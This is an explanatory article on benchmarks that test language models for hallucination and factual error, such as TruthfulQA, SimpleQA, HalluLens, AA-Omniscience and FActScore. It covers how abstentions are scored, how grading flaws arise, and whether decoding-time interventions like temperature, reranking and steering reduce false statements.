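# Hallucination tests for language models, and whether decoding-time interventions reduce factual errors as well as toxic output

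## What hallucination and toxicity are, and where generation can be changed

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Its text is usually fluent, but some of it is false and some is abusive. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although neither its source text nor established knowledge supports it. Toxicity is rude, hateful or threatening language.

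Developers can respond to both faults by training the model further or by using a decoding-time intervention, which is any change to how the model generates text that leaves its weights, the numbers fixed in training, as they are. Researchers have aimed such interventions at toxic text and at false statements, sometimes with the same technique. We need to know what hallucination tests measure before we can judge whether techniques that reduce toxic text also reduce factual errors.

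### What counts as a hallucination

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an intrinsic hallucination, which is a statement that the input text contradicts or does not support. In the example, a news article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a model's summary puts the approval in 2021.

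An extrinsic hallucination is output supported by neither the model's input nor anything the model could have learned in training. Often the input is only a question, with no source text to contradict. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

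The word "extrinsic" has changed meaning, which causes some confusion. Ji and colleagues applied it to any output that the source can neither confirm nor refute, such as a summary that adds a remark about Chinese vaccine trials to an article that never mentions them. Such an addition may well be true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark that shares several authors with the survey, instead measures extrinsic hallucination against the training data and treats an unsupported addition to a source as intrinsic. The definitions above follow *HalluLens*.

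A factual error is a false statement about the world, whatever its cause. Factual errors and hallucinations overlap, but neither category contains the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the input passage says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998. The answer is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the passage. An answer of 2001 would have been faithful to the passage but factually wrong. Calling the true answer a hallucination makes sense because someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants the terms of that contract, including the mistaken ones.

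Errors can also come from outdated training data. Bang and colleagues use the latest Summer Olympics as an example. A model whose training text ended before the 2024 Paris Games will name Tokyo. That answer is now factually wrong, but under their definition it is not a hallucination because it is consistent with the model's training data.

Definitions of hallucination differ. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include factually incorrect and logically contradictory output as well as fabrication. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, define hallucination more narrowly, as output that lacks grounding in the supplied documents or in the model's own stored knowledge. They treat a reasoning mistake such as 1 + 1 = 3 as a different kind of failure, but Kalai and colleagues list miscounted letters among intrinsic hallucinations. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted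 two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Whether a wrong answer counts toward a model's hallucination rate can therefore depend on the definition used.

Fan and colleagues also object to the training-data standard because outsiders can rarely inspect what a model learned from. Bang and colleagues get around this by drawing their questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that every major model has trained on it, but a model may have picked up a different account elsewhere. The objection seems right. In practice, both benchmarks compare answers with Wikipedia or the web, which comes close to testing for factual error.

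A statement can also cite a real paper that does not support it. Fan and colleagues describe a model that claimed a set of test questions covers time-sensitive knowledge. It cited a real paper, with the correct details, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not have caught the error.

The sentence "Only an idiot would ask that" is toxic even if a correct answer follows it. Researchers usually measure toxicity with a classifier, a program that scores how toxic a text is. The offence lies mostly in the wording, so the classifier can use the text itself as evidence. But a false sentence can be written in the same style as a true one. "Google was founded in 2001" differs from the correct sentence only in the year, which should be 1998. This is a reason to doubt, before looking at any experiment, that methods that reduce toxic text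 will also reduce factual errors.

### How a model picks the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds them one at a time. Inside the model, each token passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes a vector of numbers for the token, called an activation, and hands it on to the next layer. From the last activation the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

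pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / t)

Here sᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and t is the temperature, set by whoever runs the model. At t = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities.

In a made-up example, the prompt "The year of Google's founding is" has only three possible next tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Next token | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 |
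|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 73.1% |
| 2001 | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 26.9% |
| 1996 | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives 1998 every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 it gives a wrong year about one time in three, even though the right year is the most probable. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles every logit before the softmax, which widens the gaps between them and reduces the share of wrong years to 13%. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature nears zero, while temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even.

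The last column shows top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues proposed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). It keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p at 0.9, the tokens 1998 and 2001 together reach 91%, so 1996 is dropped. The related top-k method keeps a fixed number of top-ranked tokens, regardless of their probabilities.

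The reason to cut off unlikely tokens is that a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. Each has a tiny probability, but together they get sampled too often, and one odd choice can derail the rest of the text. Holtzman and colleagues showed this by asking GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters, small by later standards) to continue a story about English-speaking unicorns. Plain sampling drifted into gibberish. Beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence as a whole, got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university.

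Those experiments were about readable and varied text, so one should be careful about drawing conclusions from them about truth. Temperature and top-p never change the order in which the model ranks tokens. If the correct year is 1998 but the model gives 2001 the highest logit, lowering the temperature makes 2001 more likely, and greedy decoding makes it certain. These settings can remove errors that come from randomly sampling a lower-ranked token, but not errors that occur because the model ranks a false token first.

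### Where one can intervene, and who can

An intervention can correct such an error only if it brings in further information. One way to do this is token reweighting, which changes the logits or probabilities of the next token. In the example above, raising the logit of 1998 from 2 to 3 increases its probability at temperature 1 from 66.5% to 84.4%. The hard part is finding a signal that indicates which token to raise. Token reweighting also requires access to the model's logits, or at least its probabilities, at every step.

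Reranking happens after the model has finished generating. The model writes several complete answers, a scorer (another model or a rule) rates them, and the user gets the one with the highest rating. This requires only the model's text. If every answer gives the wrong year, however, the scorer has no correct one to choose.

Steering acts earlier, on the activations. It adds to, removes from, or otherwise transforms them during computation, which changes the resulting logits. This requires access to the activations, so in practice only the company that runs the model, or someone running it on their own machines, can steer it.

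Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, write the general aim of controlled generation in one line:

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · c(y)

Here p(y | x) is the model's probability of producing the text y in reply to the prompt x, and c(y) is a criterion that rates the text. Their product, rescaled to sum to one, is the distribution we want to sample from. The formula describes detoxification if c is low for toxic text, and error removal if c is 1 for correct answers and 0 for all others. This shared form is the best reason to expect a technique to work for both tasks. However, the formula assumes that c is available. A classifier that reads only the text can roughly approximate c for toxicity, but removing errors requires finding a c that tracks the facts.

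Who can try these interventions depends on access to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open model and change generation at all three places. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers send prompts through a programming interface (an API). Welleck and colleagues observed in 2024 that common APIs were increasingly withholding next-token probabilities, partly for security. Newer models are more restricted. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reports an error message to the effect that log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer; GPT-5.1 still returned some. In another thread, *GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error that rejects every temperature except the default of 1. But GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p settings when its reasoning is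 switched off, according to a post in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*.

Anthropic's recent models have similar limits. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. LiteLLM makes software for connecting to such models, and its guide *Day 0 Support* lists the same settings as unsupported on Claude Opus 5. Some APIs do let customers ban particular words or make them less likely. For the most part, however, users of closed models can only rewrite the prompt or rerank the answers. Most of the evidence on decoding-time interventions therefore comes from open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and results for the largest commercial systems are scarce.

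### Base and instruction-tuned models

The stage of training at which researchers study a model also matters. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. When given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests and gives the kind of reply people prefer. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using an instruction-tuned model, but much research on decoding uses base models.

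A base model imitates its training text, including its errors and insults. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that even a base model trained only on true statements will generate false ones. They also derive a lower bound on hallucination for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, we should expect the base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. If a birthday never appears in the data, the model has no basis for assigning the true date a higher logit than the 364 others. Reweighting or steering could then at best make the model abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know. Giving the right date would require outside information.

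Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which post-training on human preferences made models less prone to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A decoding-time intervention that stops a base model from repeating popular myths may therefore prevent far fewer errors in the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

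## Tests with short answers

The simplest way to measure how often a model gets facts wrong is to ask it questions with known answers and count the wrong replies. A person, a rule such as exact matching, or a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) compares each reply with a reference answer. Short answers are easy to grade because a reply such as "1998" either agrees with the reference or does not. Deciding which questions to ask and how to score a model that says it does not know is harder. Both decisions can change which of two models looks more accurate, and therefore whether an intervention appears to work.

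### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

Much of the research on decoding-time interventions uses TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because they hold a false belief. The questions fall into 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis.

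Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that the training text makes likely. A larger model imitates its training text more closely, so it may repeat more myths. When the researchers asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the 6.7-billion-parameter version answered that the mirror would shatter, while the full-sized version predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful in the model families they tested.

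TruthfulQA's developers tried their first questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more, without trying them on the model. Choosing questions that a particular model gets wrong is called adversarial selection. It keeps a test difficult, but it also lowers the score of the model used to select them. A score of 58% on TruthfulQA therefore does not mean that a model gives false answers to 42% of ordinary questions.

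In the main version of the test, the model writes a full sentence by greedy decoding and people grade it. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always says "No comment" scores 100%. The test therefore also scores whether answers are informative, meaning that they reduce the uncertainty raised by the question, and whether they are both truthful and informative. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, 58% of GPT-3's answers were truthful but only 21% were also informative, so nearly two-thirds of its truthful answers were uninformative. For a person with internet access, the figures were 94% and 87%. The combined score is better for judging interventions, because one that just makes a model evasive would raise the truthful score.

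Because human grading is expensive, Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller GPT-3 model to judge answers, using about 22,000 answers labelled true or false. It agreed with human graders on 90 to 96% of answers from models whose answers were not in its training data.

There are also multiple-choice scores, for which the model does not write anything. The researcher computes the probability that the model assigns to each reference answer, separately for each one. MC1 pairs one true answer with four or five false ones and gives a point if the true answer has the highest probability. MC2 uses all the true and false reference answers and measures the share of the total probability that goes to the true ones:

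MC2 = P(true answers) / [P(true answers) + P(false answers)]

Suppose a model gives two true answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and two false answers 0.03 and 0.01. MC1 is 0 because the most probable answer is false. MC2, the true answers' share of the total probability, is 0.03 / 0.07, or 43%. If an intervention raises the first true answer from 0.02 to 0.025, MC2 rises to 47%, but the same false answer remains the most probable. MC2 can therefore improve without changing what the user would read.

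### Surface cues in the answers

A model can also pick the right option without knowing the fact. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice test with the questions hidden. (TurnTrout is the online name of the researcher Alex Turner.)

The tree's first rule drops any option that would make another option true as well, since only one can be right. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about. One option says smoking weed and another says smoking marijuana, so neither can be the answer. The second rule picks the option that differs most from the others. Turner applied the rules by hand to 256 questions and got 79.6% right, but notes that this figure may be slightly too high. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% using the same rules, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

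In response, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* introduced a version of the benchmark with one true and one false answer per question, similar in length and format where possible, and compared scores on the old and new versions. If models had been exploiting the extra options, the capable ones should have scored higher on the old version, but nearly all models did better on the new one. However, random guessing earns 50% with two options and only about 20% with five, which weakens this evidence. Newer models may also be better at exploiting answer options. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without answer options, and found that reasoning models are especially good at using them.

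Whether Turner's objection applies to a study of interventions depends on how the researchers computed the score. Both rules require comparing the options. The model cannot do this in the original form of MC1, because the prompt never shows the options together. It can in the format that has since become common, where the prompt lists all the options and the model picks one.

In either format, cues within a single answer can reveal whether it is true. *judging by the cover*, a web page about an audit of TruthfulQA, lists six of them: whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, the average length of its tokens and how varied its vocabulary is. A simple statistical model given only these six cues, and not the question, can tell true answers from false ones in the new two-option version. Many of the questions invite a myth, so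 a true answer can often begin with "No". An intervention that makes a model more likely to say no, or to hedge, could therefore raise the score without correcting what the model has learned.

Bang and colleagues add that TruthfulQA's questions have probably found their way into training data and that some of its reference answers are wrong. They also criticise its multiple-choice scoring, which sums log-probabilities. Each extra token lowers the total, so a long true answer can lose to a short false one. Some answers change with time, such as the date of the most recent pandemic. Bang and colleagues regard TruthfulQA as a test of factual error rather than hallucination, since a model that repeats a myth is often consistent with its training data.

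The relation between model size and truthfulness has changed since 2021. According to *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, the most capable models now often score highest, and even base models improve as they get larger. But base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability. This fits the earlier warning that an intervention may have fewer errors to correct in an instruction-tuned model than in a base model.

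HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether a model can recognise if a given answer to a question is a hallucination. A language model wrote the wrong answers. TurnTrout advises against using this benchmark too. The wrong answers in its question-answering part are usually longer than the right ones, so a rule that labels anything over 27 characters a hallucination is correct 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5. Even without this flaw, HaluEval would be little help in evaluating interventions, because recognising a false answer is a different task from avoiding one.

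### SimpleQA and obscure facts

TruthfulQA covers mistakes that many people make, but models also get facts wrong because few texts mention them, as with the birthdays in the previous section. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, which tests models on such facts. It has 4,326 questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?"

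Human annotators wrote each question to have a single answer that does not change over time. They kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. A second annotator then answered it independently, and Wei and colleagues discarded it if the two annotators disagreed. Finally, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the remaining questions. From the mismatches, Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. One faulty question was about when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at a Canadian exhibition, which happened in both 2014 and 2015.

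A judge model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup. The reply "Wout Weghorst" is correct, and "I don't know" is not attempted. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, even though it includes the right name. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the judge model on two.

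They combine the grades in an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted ones. With c correct, i incorrect and n not attempted, it comes to

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

In 2024, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, for an F-score of 38.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, but it abstained on 35% and so gave fewer wrong answers (36.1%), for an F-score of 35.0.

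The F-score still encourages guessing. Wei and colleagues prove that a model gains by answering whenever it is at least 50% sure, but their formula implies a lower threshold. Each attempt adds 2 to the denominator, each abstention adds 1, and each correct answer also adds 2 to the numerator. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds about half the current F-score. For GPT-4o that threshold is 19%, so guesses that are wrong four times out of five would improve its score.

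In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found further problems with the test and cut it to 1,000 questions. The original contained 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, for example. They removed near-duplicates, questions with conflicting sources, and 809 questions that relied on websites whose publishers restrict AI companies' use of their content. They also corrected reference answers and balanced the mix of topics.

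Some of the changes concern grading. The original rule required a number to be right to the last significant figure, so if the reference answer was 8,282 UN volunteers, a reply of 8,333 was wrong. The new reference answer accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. The old instructions also graded a reply as incorrect if it hedged by listing several candidates without choosing one, whereas the new ones grade it as not attempted. An intervention that makes a model hedge more could therefore score differently under the two versions.

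Removing faulty questions made the test easier, so Haas and colleagues made it harder again by favouring questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got wrong. The three models that did significantly worse on the revised test than on the original were GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. This may be another effect of adversarial selection, since GPT-4o was used to select the questions and the other two are successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also used.

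In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score on the revised test without search, 55.6, followed by GPT-5 with 52.3. With tools, models answered nearly every question correctly, so a SimpleQA score means little unless we know whether the model could search. A similar test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only facts that Wikipedia supports.

### HalluLens and things that do not exist

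Any fixed set of questions can leak into training data, and a model may then memorise the answers. Bang and colleagues avoid this in HalluLens by generating new questions for every evaluation. They pick 5,000 Wikipedia pages, grouped by how central each page is in Wikipedia's network of links, because they assume models have seen more text about central topics. A language model writes a question from one section of each page, then answers it from the same section in a separate step. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of these reference answers and found that 97.2% were correct. Different sets of questions gave similar results, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point over three runs.

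Short-answer tests measure how often a model refuses to answer, how often it is wrong when it does answer, and how often it is right overall. The results below are for instruction-tuned models from 2024.

| Model | Refused | Wrong when it answered | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% |
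| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 17.3% |

No single column is enough to rank the models. GPT-4o gave the most right answers, but the largest Llama model was wrong least often when it answered. When it answered, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was wrong far less often than Mistral 7B, but only because it attempted so few questions.

Another part of HalluLens consists of questions about things that do not exist, so any description of them is a hallucination. Some prompts use names made by mixing words from the names of real species or medicines, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. Others use names that language models generated, such as a bookstore in Hong Kong called Storyhouse. Bang and colleagues checked the generated names with a web search. A judge model labels whether each reply treats the thing as real, and its labels match people's about 95% of the time.

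Averaged over both kinds of name, the largest Llama 3.1 model accepted 6.9% of the fictitious things as real, GPT-4o 42.3% and Mistral 7B 86.4%. A model can also get a low rate by refusing every question, so the rate is informative only if the model still answers questions about real things. The Gemma models declined to discuss any medicine, real or not. The smallest Llama 3.1 model accepted only 13.2% of the fictitious things, but it also refused 83% of the questions about real ones.

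### How to score an abstention

The results above show that a model can give fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and that the effect on its score depends on the scoring method. For example, suppose model A answers all 100 questions it is asked, getting 50 right and 50 wrong, while model B, also asked 100 questions, gets 40 right and 10 wrong and abstains on the other 50.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better |
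|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right / all questions) | 50% | 40% | A |
| Accuracy among attempts | 50% | 80% | B |
| F-score | 50% | 53% | B |
| Right minus wrong | 0 | 30 | B |
| Wrong / all answers that are not right | 100% | 17% | B |

A has higher accuracy, and B does better on everything else. Yet the two could be the same model with different instructions. If B had to guess on the 50 questions it skipped, and one guess in five was right, it would gain 10 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which gives exactly A's results. Similarly, an intervention that makes a model abstain less may raise its accuracy, and one that makes it abstain more may lower its share of wrong answers, even if neither improves the model's access to the facts.

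This reversal also happens with real models. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4o got 34.4% of the questions right and Claude Opus 4 got 19.2%. But GPT-4o attempted almost every question and gave wrong answers to 62.6% of the questions, while Claude Opus 4 gave wrong answers to 16.3%. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right gives −28 for GPT-4o and +3 for Claude Opus 4.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, built *AA-Omniscience* around that last kind of score. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models get no search or other tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident and state that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A judge model marks each reply as correct,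 partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of 25 is partially correct, while 28.0 is incorrect.

With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, the main score is

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds, so a model scores 0 if it is right and wrong equally often or if it abstains on every question. In November 2025, only three of 36 models had positive scores. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but scored lower because they gave more wrong answers.

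Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate:

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate in the bottom row of the table above, as Jackson and colleagues define it, is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The name is misleading. Bang and colleagues use the same term for wrong answers as a share of attempts, which would give 50% for A and 20% for B, not 100% and 17%. Jackson and colleagues' rate measures how well a model holds back when it doesn't have the right answer, so it should be read alongside accuracy. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one has a rate of 100% because it never abstained, while a model with no right answers, four wrong ones and 96 abstentions has a rate of 4%.

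### Whether grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading of benchmarks is one reason hallucinations persist after post-training. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while an abstention earns none. A guess never lowers the score, however unlikely it is to be right. If developers choose and train their models to do well on such benchmarks, we should expect those models to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

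They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability q can then expect

q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive exactly when q is greater than t, so the model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points at 90%.

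Under this rule, model A beats model B by 50 to 40 when there is no penalty. At a threshold of 20%, the penalty is 0.25 and they tie at 37.5, because one in five of A's extra guesses was right. At 75%, A scores −100 and B scores 10. At 90%, B scores −50, less than the 0 it would get by abstaining on every question. The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong answer does more harm in a hospital than in a quiz.

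This proposal differs from earlier penalties for wrong answers in two ways. First, the test tells the model how confident it must be to answer. AA-Omniscience tells models to answer only if they are confident, but one model may answer at 60% confidence and another only at 90%. Kalai and colleagues argue that no single model can be best when the threshold is hidden, unless it is always right. Second, they want the penalties in mainstream benchmarks, including those for coding, because they doubt that a few special hallucination tests can outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

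*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts this argument and extends it to reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. If a reward model scores long and confident answers higher than accurate ones, training will push the language model towards detailed fabrication.

The calculation is correct, but it shows only that guessing raises a model's expected score, not that benchmarks are why models guess. Showing that would require training similar models under different grading rules and comparing them, and Kalai and colleagues do not report such an experiment. There is also some evidence that benchmarks do not fully determine how often a model guesses. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted 36% of the questions, GPT-5 Mini 40%, and OpenAI's o3 99%, although their developers all faced much the same benchmarks. Benchmarks may still make guessing more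 common.

A stated threshold also works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. When Wei and colleagues prompted models to give a confidence percentage with each answer, higher percentages went with higher accuracy, but the percentages were consistently too high. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a model that gives 90% confidence for answers that are right 60% of the time would answer when it should abstain. Wei and colleagues got a better measure of confidence by asking each question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer came up. For OpenAI's o1-preview, that frequency roughly matched the chance that the answer was right.

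Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A reply may be partly right or appropriately vague, as when a model says a birthday is in autumn. They still consider three categories better than two, which seems right for short questions.

### Scores in late 2026

Recent scores come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision of the test that drops questions most models were answering correctly. The test is designed to be taken without search. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score (formerly called the Omniscience Index) of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The best score at the original launch was 4.8. The change of questions does not explain the rise, because most models score lower on the revised set than on the old one.

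Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Artificial Analysis highlights only the top three models on each measure, so we calculated some of the other values from the formulas and marked them with "about" or "under" in the table.

| Model | Net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | 11% |
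| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 47 | under 49% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon resemble models A and B. Fable would lead by about nine points on accuracy alone, but it gives wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, compared with about 5% for Carbon. Argon gives even fewer wrong answers, but it gets less than half of the questions right.

Even the strongest models of late 2026 therefore differ greatly in how often they abstain. The smaller open models used in most research on interventions do too, as the HalluLens results show. Studies need to report the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions before and after an intervention, because accuracy or hallucination rate alone does not show whether the intervention corrected wrong answers or changed how often the model answered. The choice of judge model can also affect the measured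 gain.

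## Tests of long answers and of answers based on a source

A short-answer test checks one fact per question, but people also ask models for biographies, explanations and summaries that contain dozens of facts. A single grade of right or wrong does not suit such answers. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Most tests of long answers therefore split each answer into claims and grade each claim separately.

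### Grading claim by claim

Suppose a model writes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that mentions a role in *The Devil's Advocate* and says Taylor Hackford directed the film. A typical grader would check it in five steps.

1. **Extract the claims.** A language model breaks the text into short statements that each contain one piece of information, such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford".
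2. **Make each claim self-contained.** Nobody can check that statement without knowing which film it means, so the model puts the title back in.
3. **Retrieve evidence.** The grader looks for relevant passages in Wikipedia, on the web or in a supplied document.
4. **Judge support.** A judge model decides whether the passages support the claim.
5. **Aggregate.** The grader combines the verdicts into a score, usually the share of claims that have support. This share is called precision.

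Each step can go wrong. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Hackford claim to show how retrieval fails. Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not name the film's director, but the film's page does. A grader that reads only the actor's page will mark a true claim as unsupported.

### FActScore

FActScore is the precision of an answer measured against a chosen source of knowledge:

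FActScore = supported claims / all claims

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, from famous to obscure, and paid annotators to check every fact against Wikipedia. A system's score is the average share of facts that Wikipedia supported, counting only the prompts it answered. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

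PerplexityAI scored low even though it could have copied the right Wikipedia page. It often copied unrelated search results, which the annotators labelled irrelevant, and judging by the published percentages, irrelevant facts lower the score. Without them, it would have scored about 85%. Its citations did not indicate accuracy, since 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported sentences had one.

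Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model to judge each claim. Their reported error of below 2% is the difference between the overall scores from automatic and human checking, using the best variant for each system. One variant was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI.

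A total can also be right when many of the individual grades are wrong. Suppose an answer has 100 claims, of which 60 are true, and the grader rejects 15 true claims and accepts 15 false ones. The score is still the correct 60%, although the grader misjudged 30 claims. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access check 786 biographical claims, and the automatic FActScore agreed with the majority on only 70.0% of them.

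An intervention may stop the grader's errors from cancelling out. If it removed only the 15 false claims that the grader had accepted, true precision would rise from 60% to 71%, but the grader would accept 45 of the remaining 85 claims, so measured precision would fall to 53%.

FActScore also does not measure what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision even though it explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had comparable scores in 2023, although GPT-4's biographies contained 61 facts on average and ChatGPT's 37. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of facts and the abstention rate with the score, and anyone testing an intervention should do the same.

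A model can raise its precision just by writing less. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 to 500 words and changed nothing else in the prompt. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

When the researchers falsified the first sentence of each biography, the precision of the second sentence dropped by only half a point, which suggests that early errors do little to cause later ones. They conclude that a model gives its most reliable knowledge first and then has to use less reliable details. An intervention that only shortened GPT-4o's biographies from 500 words to 100 would therefore raise their precision by four points without correcting any errors.

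Precision also depends heavily on the evidence available to the grader. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) used the same 183 people and found support for only 13.3% of the claims in GPT-4o mini's biographies. GPT-4o is a stronger model, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13% and over 90%. Zhao and colleagues' grader searches Google whenever Wikipedia does not support a claim, while the grader in *Beyond Precision* checks claims against a fixed set of retrieved passages. The second grader labelled most claims "not supported" rather than "contradicted", so many of them may be true.

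### LongFact, SAFE and F1@K

LongFact, which Jerry Wei and others released in 2024, extends this kind of test beyond biographies, with 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. Its grader, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), follows the five steps above but also discards claims that it classifies as irrelevant to the question. It runs five Google searches by default for each remaining claim, using the results of each search to write the next query, and then rates the claim.

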